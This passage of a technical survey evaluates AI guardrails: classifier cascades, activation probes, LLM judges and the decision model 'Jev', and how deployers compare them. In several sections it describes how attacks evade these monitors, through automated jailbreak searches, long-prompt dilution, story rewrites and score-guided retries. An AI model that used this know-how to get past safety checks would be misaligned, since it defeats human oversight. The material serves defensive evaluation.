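Most of the drop in refusals that Anthropic reports came before the cascade. Anthropic describes the change from the first version to the latest as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38 is the increase in refusals, in percentage points, when the first version guarded a model. The 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that the latest system flagged in a shadow deployment, in which a guardrail runs alongside the live service without acting on what it flags. When Cunningham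 and colleagues measured refusals for all four systems, the previous system's refusal rate was only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

The evidence on attacks is also limited. The final system has the lowest rate of serious bypasses, but that rate is based on one success in 198,000 attempts. Even if every attempt were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the previous system. No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The results do support the more modest conclusion that Anthropic cut the cost of running the guardrail by more than 95% with no apparent loss of protection.

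### Why probes are so cheap

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Most of the computation goes into producing the numbers, which the guarded model has to do anyway.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe on all 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each, needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. At the same two operations per parameter, Gemma itself needs about 54 billion, more than 100,000 times as many as the probe.

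Probes also fall outside Ball and colleagues' main theorem, which covers only filters that can't see inside the model. A model that had solved the puzzle and decrypted a hidden request would have to represent the request somewhere in its activations. A probe might still fail to recognize it, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

A company renting a model through an API usually can't use a probe. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, so the deployer has to train a new one whenever that model changes.

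A probe that scores every token is harder to train than you might expect from its simple arithmetic, because a conversation labeled harmful may begin with several harmless paragraphs that the probe shouldn't learn to flag. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight in training to the passages the probe scored highest. Without these changes, more attacks got through.

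### Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This work informed the probes it now uses in Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that does well on short prompts can do much worse on long ones. The table compares a simple probe, which averages over the whole prompt, with the improved probe they chose and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge.

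| | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Improved probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks missed that build up over several messages | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Attacks missed that a model had rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.0% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

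The simple probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The improved probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. Training on long prompts also works, but it took 22 times as much compute.

The improved probe's weighted error is nearly as low as the judge's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe missed about twice as many attacks as the judge in two of the categories above, and a deployer worried about determined attackers would probably give those misses more weight.

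Kramár and colleagues then built a cascade with two thresholds, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only the prompts whose probe scores fall between the two. Escalating about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. By the formula, escalating 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as checking every prompt with Flash, while a fiftieth of the cost corresponds to escalating about 2%. The two figures probably describe different thresholds, or the escalated prompts were shorter than average.

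The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the cascades is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Their cascade makes an existing level of protection much cheaper, but a deployer who needs more protection has to find it elsewhere.

### OpenAI's topic filter

Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse begin with a fast classifier that determines only whether content is about biology. A check that uses more compute then examines the content that is. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI activated its biological and chemical safeguards for that product as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI likewise says it scans "certain conversations" with the later GPT-5.6 to block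 unsafe replies in real time.

Recognizing a topic is much easier than recognizing bad intent, so a topic filter can be small and still miss very little. But a filter for biology also has to escalate every biology student's homework. If 3% of a service's traffic is about biology, r can't fall much below 3% however good the filter is. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead, so it doesn't have to escalate homework, but those signs are harder to detect than a topic. A topic filter also doesn't help with harms that can come up in any conversation, such as leaking a customer's address.

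Some checks don't allow this kind of saving. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior, such as exceeding its authority, whenever anyone outside the company uses the model with tools. OpenAI accepts what it calls a "significant compute cost" to do this.

### Escalating when the first check is unsure

With a typed decision model, a deployer can accept the verdict when the highest probability is above a threshold and escalate the rest. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, with Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. The judges mostly had to choose the better of two answers, so the results may not carry over to guardrails.

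On 1,610 pairs of answers, the cascade escalated 31% and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than Astra alone, at 41% of Astra's fee. Jev's fee is well under 1% of Astra's, so the formula predicts about 32%. The escalated pairs were probably harder than average, and Astra costs more when it reasons for longer. A deployer who estimates c₂ from ordinary requests may therefore budget too little.

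The saving depends heavily on the task. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than Astra. The cascade matched Astra's accuracy but escalated 74% of the pairs, so it saved only about a quarter of the fee.

This approach fails when the first judge is wrong with high confidence. Between 12% and 21% of Jev's errors in choosing the better answer had a confidence of at least 0.9, so a cascade with its cutoff at 0.9 would not have escalated them. Confidence was also a weaker signal when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. Adding a second cheap judge may not help, since Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which three other inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

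In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a case in which confidence is almost useless for telling Jev's right answers from its wrong ones. They gave Jev a log of events and a one-line summary that left out the latest event. Depending on the test, Jev followed the outdated summary in 61% to 100% of cases, even though the log contradicted it. They scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being no better than chance. The score was 0.83 when the mistake was Jev's own and 0.53 when it came from the summary. When the answer depended on just two events in the log, the score was 0.26, so Jev tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

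A shop's guardrail could run into the same problem. If a customer's record shows an approved refund and a later entry withdraws the approval, a guardrail that receives only an old summary, or relies on it over the record, may confidently allow the payment. Letting the model hand the question to a stronger one doesn't solve this. When Yang and colleagues added that option on a set of real decision tasks, Jev chose it for only three of its 40 errors.

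One remedy is to escalate requests based on the stakes as well as the first check's confidence. The shop could send every refund above $200 to the second check, however sure the first one is. It could also send a random 1% of passed requests to the second check, which would raise the average cost in the earlier example from 6 units to about 7. But random checks find rare mistakes slowly. If a service receives 100 harmful requests a day and the first check passes five of them, a 1% sample would include one of those missed requests about every 20 days.

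### Small classifiers against LLM judges

*GuardNet* directly compares a small classifier with general-purpose language models. The classifier, also called GuardNet, is a product of the Brazilian company Quickium and averages the scores of three neural networks with about 47 million parameters in total. Its developers tested it on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public collection that none of the classifiers had seen, and prompted four open language models to judge the same prompts.

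| | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 billion | 87% | 19% | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 91% | 8% | 0.807 |
| GuardNet | 47 million | 85% | 53% | 0.714 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 100% | 87% | 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 28% | 3% | 0.428 |

GuardNet took about 50 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than the four language models tested as judges on the same machine. It caught nearly as many harmful prompts as the two best judges but flagged far more harmless ones. Size alone didn't guarantee a good judge, since Phi-3 flagged almost every prompt and Qwen2.5 missed most of the harmful ones. All four judges are small, older models, so the test is weak evidence of how GuardNet compares with the best judges now available.

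The figures are rough. The developers chose each model's best threshold on the test prompts, which inflates every F1 in the table. Llama's listed F1 is also inconsistent with its two rates, which would give about 0.91 with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. GuardNet's F1 was 0.92 on the developers' own set of 50 prompts, which they used to guide the design.

GuardNet's developers see it as a complement to large language models, not a replacement, which suggests using it as the first stage of a cascade. It would be a poor first stage on these prompts. It would escalate more than half of the harmless ones, so the cascade would cost more than half as much as running the second check alone, and the cascade could never catch more than 85% of the harmful ones. The harmless prompts in JBB-Behaviors deliberately cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, so GuardNet should escalate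 far less of a shop's everyday traffic. A deployer can check this by running GuardNet on a day's real requests and counting the escalations.

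## Which criteria conflict with one another?

Some conflicts between criteria are unavoidable because they follow from how any guardrail works. Others occur only in certain products, and a better design could satisfy both criteria. Few studies measure several criteria on the same items, which is necessary to tell the two kinds of conflict apart.

### One comparison, several criteria

*Same Attack, Different Judge*, the broadest comparison so far, tested Jev, five LLM judges (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of the open-weight model GLM), the guard model Llama Guard 3 and the encoder classifier Prompt Guard 2. The four tasks were moderating users' requests, spotting instructions planted in the text an agent retrieves, choosing between a user's task and an attacker's, and recognizing phishing emails. Most results come from 100 cases per condition, and every system received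 the same cases.

For moderation, the researchers used the questions and thresholds that TypeSafe recommends for Jev. Each judge answered four yes-or-no questions about a message, such as whether it asks for help breaking the law, and rated its severity from 0 to 3. A probability of 0.35 on any question was enough to send the message to review, and 0.70 was usually enough to block it. The table counts both outcomes as flags. Its last two columns show how often a verdict changed when the researchers resubmitted the same item.

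| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Median response | Verdicts changed, moderation | Verdicts changed, phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 0.7 s | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 4.6 s | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 3.9 s | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 11.1 s | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 8.7 s | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 23.9 s | 8.6% | 1.5% |

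Jev was the fastest and most consistent judge, but it also raised the most false alarms. Across both tasks, the LLM judges changed 1.5% to 8.6% of their verdicts, although the paper's text gives a narrower range of 4.0% to 8.6%. Jev's rate matches two other measurements cited by Tang and Zheng, in which 4 of 510 labels and at most 1.33% of 300 decisions changed.

Each of the first two columns is based on only 100 prompts, so small differences mean little. The 95% confidence interval for Jev's false-positive rate is 19% to 36%, which overlaps the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol but not the one for GLM-5.2. As in the over-refusal benchmarks, the harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones.

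The researchers accessed the LLM judges through another company's relay, which may have added to the delays. The relay didn't pass on token probabilities, so each judge had to write a probability into its answer, which may make the judges look less robust than they are. The study covers one version of Jev. The table omits Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 because they can't answer the four questions.

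Such a comparison can easily go wrong. In an early run with requests translated into Chinese, the attack success rate was 8% against Jev and 23% to 38% against the LLM judges. The researchers then found that the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests. Once they had all 100 requests translated, the gap disappeared.

### Robust on one task, weak on another

The study measures an attack by the share of a system's correct flags that the attack turns into passes. On moderation, Jev lost a far smaller share than the GPT judges. On phishing, Jev and the GPT judges lost about the same share, and the GLM judges lost the smallest.

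| | Moderation flags lost to the most effective attack | Phishing emails caught with no attack | Phishing flags lost to one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 9% | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 64% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 61% | 28% |
| GLM judges | 15–28% | 77–81% | 8–11% |

The attack in the last column combines two attacks that never got a request past Jev on moderation. The researchers suggest that Jev does well when there is a clear rule to check and less well when it has to judge a message as a whole. That explanation is based on one collection of English emails, and Jev's 29% is a share of only 62 flagged emails.

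Llama Guard 3 had the worst result. A different attack made it miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught. The same attack had no effect on Jev and made Prompt Guard 2 more likely to flag inputs on another task. A deployer therefore can't use one robustness figure for every task, even with the same guardrail.

In the moderation study, answering the altered messages would have been much less harmful than answering the originals, so a judge that let them through may have been right. The study didn't check what a guarded model would have written in reply.

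### Strict verdicts and false alarms

For a single guardrail with a threshold, the conflict between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests is unavoidable, because lowering the threshold can only add flags. Changing the guardrail's input can create the same conflict. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for agents that act in physical surroundings. When one of them, EMBGuard, received the agent's camera image as well as text, its false-positive rate fell from 26.8% to 18.1%, and the agent completed 50.7% of its safe tasks, up from 45.2%. According to the paper, the image diluted the signs of danger, so EMBGuard flagged fewer harmless instructions but also let attacks through.

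Detecting more harmful requests and raising fewer false alarms don't necessarily conflict when comparing different guardrails. GLM-5.1 flagged 89% of harmful requests, compared with 79% for Jev, and 12% of harmless ones, fewer than half as many as Jev. Retuning Jev wouldn't close that gap, because a higher threshold would reduce its false alarms but couldn't raise its detection rate. The measured rates are uncertain, so a larger test might shrink the difference.

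The threshold still matters to anyone who uses Jev. Husain and Saha (2026) observe in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave a decision model's threshold at the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. The 27% comes from a lower threshold of 0.35, which the researchers took unchanged from TypeSafe's strict policy. At 0.50, Jev wrongly blocked 9.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, although those were different prompts.

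*Same Attack, Different Judge* links Jev's false alarms to its robustness, arguing that a judge that interprets every question strictly is hard to trick into lifting a block but also flags borderline requests. The other judges don't fit this pattern. The GPT judges flagged more harmless requests than the GLM judges, yet the most effective attack removed about twice as many of their flags, or more. Six systems are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a judge can be robust without flagging many harmless requests.

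Wording the policy question more clearly may reduce both missed violations and false alarms. TypeSafe warns that Jev answers a question exactly as written, so a loosely worded one can flag requests the deployer didn't mean to forbid. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that stating a policy's boundaries explicitly improved detection and reduced false alarms. A deployer who gets too many false alarms should therefore try clearer questions before raising the threshold.

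### Speed, accuracy and flexibility

The two most accurate judges on moderation, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3, were also the slowest, but a fast guardrail can be as accurate as a slow one. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail trained to check agents' actions. On 7,033 records, the guardrail was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a text-writing model whose median delay was almost nine times as long. Jev itself scored 75.9%. The three systems had different prompts and training, so the test doesn't show which design is best. Jev-Guard's accuracy also varied widely by task. On a collection of vulnerable code, it was 96.9% for single functions and 50.0% for pairs.

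Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* gives a second example. The company tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails resembling its hardest cases and measured how many attacks each caught at 99% precision. Most caught only a small fraction, and Jev stood out only for its low price, consistent with its weak phishing results in the other study. OpenAI's Decisions API, a competitor to Jev, caught most of the attacks that a large language model caught, with much lower cost and delay. Abnormal sells email security, so it has a stake in how well ready-made models perform.

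*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and latency. Red Hat published it on October 2, 2026, less than three weeks after Jev's release. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it offers guardrails as part of its OpenShift AI product (*Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*). A buyer would also need flip rates and tests with adaptive attackers before relying on such a comparison.

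The Red Hat article says the flexibility of LLM judges is in tension with both reliability and portability. The conflict with reliability looks incidental, since Jev accepts any written question, as an LLM judge does, yet changed only 1% of its moderation verdicts on resubmission. Customers can use Jev only on TypeSafe's servers, and this lack of portability is a drawback, but it comes from a business decision and not from a limit of the format. Tang and Zheng found at least fifteen open systems with a similar interface.

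### Fast for users, fast for attackers

A guardrail that answers quickly also helps attackers who learn by trial and error. *Same Attack, Different Judge* tested an automated search that had eight tries at each of 50 blocked requests. The search took about 200 seconds against Jev and 1,600 against GPT-6 Astra. It succeeded on five requests against Jev and 11 against Astra, a difference that could be due to chance.

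| | Time for the search | Requests that got through | Search time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | about 200 s | 5 of 50 | 40 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 1,600 s | 11 of 50 | 145 s |

The search had fewer successes against Jev, but it got results more than three times as fast. The comparison probably makes Jev look better than it is, because the search drew mostly on attacks that already worked against LLM judges.

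Part of this conflict is unavoidable, since a guardrail can't answer honest users quickly and attackers slowly unless it can tell them apart. But honest users rarely need hundreds of verdicts in a few minutes. If a service accepted one message per account every ten seconds, 400 tries from one account would take over an hour with either judge, and each reply would still be as fast as before.

Such a limit doesn't slow an attacker who practices outside the service. Anyone can buy access to Jev, and the full search against it cost $0.05. A slow judge doesn't remove this risk either, because the attacker can run many searches in parallel. For this kind of practice, price and access probably matter more than how long each check takes.

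### Should verdicts be unpredictable?

A guardrail that always gives the same verdict on the same message is easier to test and audit. It is also easier to exploit, because a message that gets through once will keep getting through until somebody fixes the guardrail.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that making a language model deterministic, so that it gives the same answer to a prompt every time, hides its uncertainty over other possible answers and cuts off useful lines of reasoning. The paper also warns that deterministic tests miss rare failures. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, 16 random replies will include at least one about 15% of the time, but a single deterministic reply may look safe. The arithmetic is correct, but the paper describes some of its main results for particular models as simulated, so they are weak evidence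 of how often deterministic tests miss such failures.

Most of this argument concerns models that write text, where one question can have many good answers. A guardrail applying a policy usually has to give one verdict on each item. It can express its uncertainty as a probability and still apply the same threshold every time. An LLM judge can also sample several lines of reasoning and take a vote, using a fixed seed to make the result repeatable. The warning about tests applies mainly to the guarded model, which needs repeated testing if it samples its replies, even behind a deterministic guardrail. Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-identical output is very valuable for debugging and some audits.

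The point about stable targets does apply to filters. Suppose a deployer has two deterministic guardrails, A and B, and an attacker has found a message that always gets past A but never past B.

| Arrangement | Gets through on the first try | Gets through within ten tries on one account | Can an auditor replay the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Pick A or B at random for each message | 50% | 99.9% | Only if the log records the choice |
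| Pick A or B at random once for each account | 50% | 50% | Yes, if the log records the choice |
| Require both A and B to pass the message | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Picking a guardrail at random for each message halves the attacker's chance on the first try, but retries soon cancel the benefit. The deployer can notice the failed tries, so random choice is more useful on a service that suspends accounts after a few blocks. Picking once per account removes the benefit of retrying, though the attacker can open a second account, and two customers with the same harmless question may get different treatment for as long as they stay. Requiring each message to pass both guardrails is the safest arrangement in this example, but it uses more computing and blocks every harmless message that either guardrail would block.

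The conflict between audits and unpredictability can be avoided. If the deployer logs the guardrail's random choices and keeps them secret, an attacker can't predict them but an auditor can repeat them. The retry problem described earlier, however, is unavoidable for any guardrail whose verdict on an item can change.

Accidental randomness in a guardrail's verdicts seems to offer little protection. GPT-6 Astra changed 7.5% of its moderation verdicts when given the same input again, yet the automated search still got more requests past it than past Jev. Some of those requests may have got through only because the search tried again.

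### Explanations, scores and secrecy

Users need to know why a guardrail blocked them, but whatever they learn, an attacker learns too. That much is forced, and the deployer can only choose how much to reveal. A plain pass or block carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. According to Tang and Zheng, Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 from 0.01 to 1.00, so each one can carry up to

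log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits

An attacker can see from the scores that a change has helped even while the verdict is still "block". *Same Attack, Different Judge* tested how much this matters by repeating the automated search with the scores hidden.

| | Successes with scores shown | Successes with scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

Hiding the scores made no clear difference to how often the search succeeded, but successful searches against Jev needed a median of six tries instead of four. The search had only nine phrases to choose from and eight tries per request, so an attacker with better tools might gain more from seeing the scores. The result supports the earlier advice not to depend on secrecy. Jev's record on moderation also supports it, because the researchers used questions that TypeSafe publishes.

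Scores also help the defender. When the most effective moderation attack got seven requests past Jev, Jev's confidence in the severity rating was below 0.7 each time. A rule that sent verdicts with confidence below 0.7 to a person would have caught all seven, although it would also send some harmless requests to review.

The deployer can avoid most of the conflict by giving users and auditors different information. A blocked user can see the rule and the quoted passage, as recommended earlier, and an auditor can also see the scores and thresholds. The explanation given to users still helps an attacker choose what to change, so a service facing serious attackers might name only the rule, which will make appeals harder for some honest users.

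A guardrail can give more detailed reasons with little added delay. In one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, asking Jev for 17 labels at once instead of one raised the median delay from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds. A deployer can therefore ask a separate question for each rule and learn which rule caused a block. Separate questions also didn't seem to create a new weakness, because attacks aimed at one of Jev's moderation questions moved its other answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average.

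### Criteria that improve together

A wide margin between an item's score and the threshold helps with both consistency and robustness, because rounding and an attacker's edits can change a verdict only by moving the score across the threshold. Jev's severity score changed in 75% of resubmissions, but its verdict changed in only 1%. Only five of the 79 harmful requests it flagged scored within 0.2 of the threshold.

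The evidence that wide margins also stop attackers is weaker. Each judge lost at most 5% of its flags when harmful requests were surrounded by up to 16,000 tokens of harmless text. The researchers wanted to compare requests near the threshold with requests far from it, but Jev's "near" group was farther from the threshold than its "far" group, so the test can't show whether wide margins kept the losses small.

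A margin that is wide enough for one kind of change may be too narrow for another. One attack got nothing past Jev but lowered its average severity rating from 2.53 to 2.23. Under the policy, a rating below 2.0 does not turn a review into a block, so a slightly stronger version of the attack might have succeeded. A count of successful attacks leaves out such near misses, but deployers can spot them by logging scores during attack tests.

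A guardrail can be consistent and still be wrong. Llama Guard 3 gave the same verdict every time the researchers resubmitted a phishing case, but it caught only 52% of the phishing emails even without an attack. Jev's wrongful blocks are probably as stable as its correct ones, so if it blocks a customer's harmless question, asking again is unlikely to change the result.

Moving the threshold away from the scores of harmful items brings it closer to those of harmless ones, so it can't widen the margin for both. To widen both margins, the guardrail has to separate the two groups better, through clearer questions or more training. A deployer can check this separation by plotting the scores of known harmful and harmless items. If there is a gap between the groups, a threshold in the middle of it will produce few errors of either kind and few verdicts that flip.

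## How should a deployer choose between guardrails?

No guardrail in the comparisons so far came first on every criterion, so a deployer needs a way to turn several results into one decision. A common approach is to put all the results on the same scale and average them.

### Averaging the scores

Wang and colleagues compare guardrails using their Security-Efficiency-Utility framework, which has five metrics. The two security metrics are the attack success rate and the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through. The efficiency metrics are the delay and GPU memory that the guardrail adds, and the utility metric is the false-positive rate. They tested 13 guardrail setups on a small Llama 3 model, using nine kinds of attack. They rescaled each metric so that the best setup scored 1 and the worst 0, then averaged the five scores.

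| | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks the guardrail passed | Average of the five scores | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 23.7% | – | – | – |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 16.3% | 59.7% | 0.83 | 1 |
| Llama Guard, first version, checking replies | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.79 | 2 |
| WildGuard, checking replies | 15.8% | 15.8% | 0.78 | 4 |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% | 0.51 | 13 |

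Prompt Guard ranked first although it let through about 60% of the attacks. GuardReasoner, which reasons before each verdict, had the lowest attack success rate but ranked last because it was slow and used a lot of memory, and those two metrics make up 40% of the average. A company that rents its guardrail has no reason to care about GPU memory. Without that metric, WildGuard moves from fourth place to first and Prompt Guard drops to fourth.

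Llama Guard's second place is even harder to justify, because the guardrail lowered the attack success rate by only about one percentage point. When a guardrail checks replies, an attack counts as getting past it only if the reply was harmful, so the guarded model's own refusals improve the guardrail's score.

The delay metric is the difference between two average response times, so it can't show how long the slowest checks take. Mistakes may also make a prompt filter look faster, because wrongly blocking a request saves the time the model would have spent writing a reply, which lowers the average.

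Averaging over attacks also hides differences between them. One of the nine, X-Teaming, adapts to the model's replies over several messages and succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 setups. GuardReasoner cut the average success rate of the other eight attacks from about 15% to under 4% but did not lower X-Teaming's. Wang and colleagues conclude that no guardrail is best on every metric and that the right choice depends on the deployment.

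### How a bad product can change the winner

Rescaled averages have another weakness, which four invented guardrails can illustrate. (They are unrelated to guardrails A and B in earlier examples.) The score for each metric is

score = (worst value − own value) / (worst value − best value)

| | Attack success rate | Delay | Average score, A to C only | Average score with D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
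| A | 10% | 100 ms | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| B | 20% | 40 ms | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 30% | 110 ms | 0 | 0.46 |
| D | 12% | 1,000 ms | – | 0.45 |

Among the first three, B beats A by 0.75 to 0.57. Adding D puts A ahead by 0.97 to 0.75, although neither A nor B has changed. A's delay of 100 milliseconds was close to the worst of the first three but is short compared with D's full second, so A's delay score rises from 0.14 to 0.94. D is worse than A on both metrics, so nobody should buy it, but including it changes whether A or B ranks first. A vendor could exploit this by choosing which competitors to include in a comparison.

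Fixing both ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0 and 500 milliseconds, prevents this reversal. But a guardrail could still make up for missing attacks by being fast, and the deployer would still have to choose the weights.

If the deployer can estimate what each mistake costs, money provides the weights:

daily cost = missed harmful requests × cost of each + wrongful blocks × cost of each + running cost

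In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, the stricter guardrail made about 950 extra wrongful blocks for each extra harmful request it caught. Running costs aside, it is the better choice only if a missed request does more than 950 times as much harm as a wrongful block. This method suits frequent, limited harms such as spam. It works poorly for weapons, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a miss, and the number of misses depends on what attackers do.

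### Limits first

A safer method is to discard every guardrail that breaks a hard limit, then every one that another guardrail beats on all the remaining criteria. In the invented example, A beats C and D on both metrics, so A and B remain whether or not D is in the comparison. A delay limit of 50 milliseconds would leave only B. With a limit of 150 milliseconds, the deployer has to decide whether halving the attack success rate by choosing A is worth another 60 milliseconds of delay.

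The second step usually removes few options. Of the 13 setups that Wang and colleagues scored, only one, GradSafe, is worse than another on all five metrics. Most exclusions therefore come from the limits, and a badly chosen limit can exclude the best guardrail.

Uber's limit of 100 milliseconds ruled out a model that, in tests by Pal and colleagues, let through about half as many attacks as the one they chose. The two models were about the same size, but the slower one took a median of 150 milliseconds instead of 95. It let through 7% of attacks instead of 15%, and 1% of off-topic requests instead of 5%. It also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 96% to 99% compared with 99% to 100%. Uber may have good reasons for its limit, but a deployer should look at the options just outside a limit before discarding them.

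### From a harm to a shortlist

Before comparing products, the deployer should write down the harm it wants to prevent and who might cause it. Each requirement should be specific enough to test, such as "a stranger who spends an afternoon trying must not get another customer's address" rather than "the assistant must be safe". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, makes this the first step for developers in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Under this guidance, developers should turn each policy into a requirement and state which attackers and assumptions it covers.

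The US standards agency NIST recommends a similar exercise in its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST also recommends identifying the chain of tasks an attacker would have to complete and how much the model could help with each. This can simplify the choice, because a guardrail that reliably blocks one essential task may be enough.

The description of the attacker should include skills, time and money. For example, in its rules on protecting models from theft, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) describes outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A shop's attackers will be far weaker, but with a description this specific, testers know when they have tried hard enough.

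The next step is to set limits on delay and false positives. The delay limit should apply to the slowest 1% of checks at the busiest hour, or to whole tasks if the assistant makes many checks in a row. The deployer can base the false-positive limit on how many mistakes it can correct. If a service receives 100,000 requests a day and its staff can handle 50 complaints about wrongful blocks, the limit is 0.05%, assuming everyone who is wrongly blocked complains. Before signing a contract, the deployer also has to decide which actions should fail open and which should fail closed.

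The deployer can then start with the tests that take the least effort. A fixed test set rules out the clearly unsuitable candidates. The rest can run in shadow mode on the deployer's own traffic. At Uber, this revealed legitimate requests that the guardrail's list of permitted tasks had left out. Adaptive attacks take the most effort, so they can wait until two or three candidates remain, and each candidate should face attackers with the same skills and budget.

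NIST advises comparing the testers' expertise, resources and time with those of real attackers. If the testers have less, the company can make up for this by giving them more access to the model or by splitting a hard task into easier parts. The testers should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn.

The deployer should repeat the same tests whenever the guardrail, the guarded model or the written policy changes. Keeping the test requests and limits on file makes this much less work than the first round. It also stops the deployer from quietly relaxing a limit because the current product no longer meets it.

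### How many test requests?

By the 3/n rule, a deployer who runs about 6,000 harmless requests through a guardrail without a false alarm can be 95% confident that it wrongly flags less than 0.05% of such requests. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests, and a limit of 1% takes about 300.

A test that allows no false alarms also rejects many good guardrails. A guardrail with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, would raise an average of 0.6 false alarms in 6,000 requests and fail the test 45% of the time. A larger test can allow a few false alarms and still give the same confidence.

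| False alarms allowed | Harmless requests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 75% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 87% |
| 3 | 15,500 | 93% |

In every row, a guardrail whose true false-alarm rate is exactly 0.05% has a 5% chance of passing. The deployer must choose the row before the test starts, because starting with 6,000 requests and adding more after each false alarm gives a bad guardrail several chances to pass.

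These tests need less labor than their size suggests, because harmful requests are usually so rare in live traffic that staff only have to read the requests the guardrail flags. The sample should cover several weeks and many customers, because 6,000 requests from one customer's automated script are little evidence of how the guardrail will handle other customers' requests. A company that wants to confirm the limit separately in five languages needs five samples of this size.

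The same arithmetic works for delay. If 300 checks all finish within the time limit, the deployer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of checks will. An earlier example required 99.95% for tasks with 20 checks, and showing that takes about 6,000 checks with none late. The sample has to include busy periods.

Detection rates are less precise because harmful examples are scarce. If a guardrail catches 90 of 100 harmful requests, its true detection rate on such requests is probably between 83% and 94%. If it catches 360 of 400, the range narrows to 87% to 93%.

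Two guardrails are easier to compare if both are tested on the same harmful requests, because only the requests that one catches and the other misses affect the comparison. Suppose one guardrail catches 15 requests that the other misses, and misses five that the other catches. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

### Rules for actions, judgment for meaning

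Ordinary code can handle checks that don't require understanding language, such as whether a payment exceeds $500, whether the recipient is on an approved list, or whether a user has permission to open a file. It gives the same answer every time, however a message is worded. In these cases, an action should go ahead only if both the code and the guardrail allow it.

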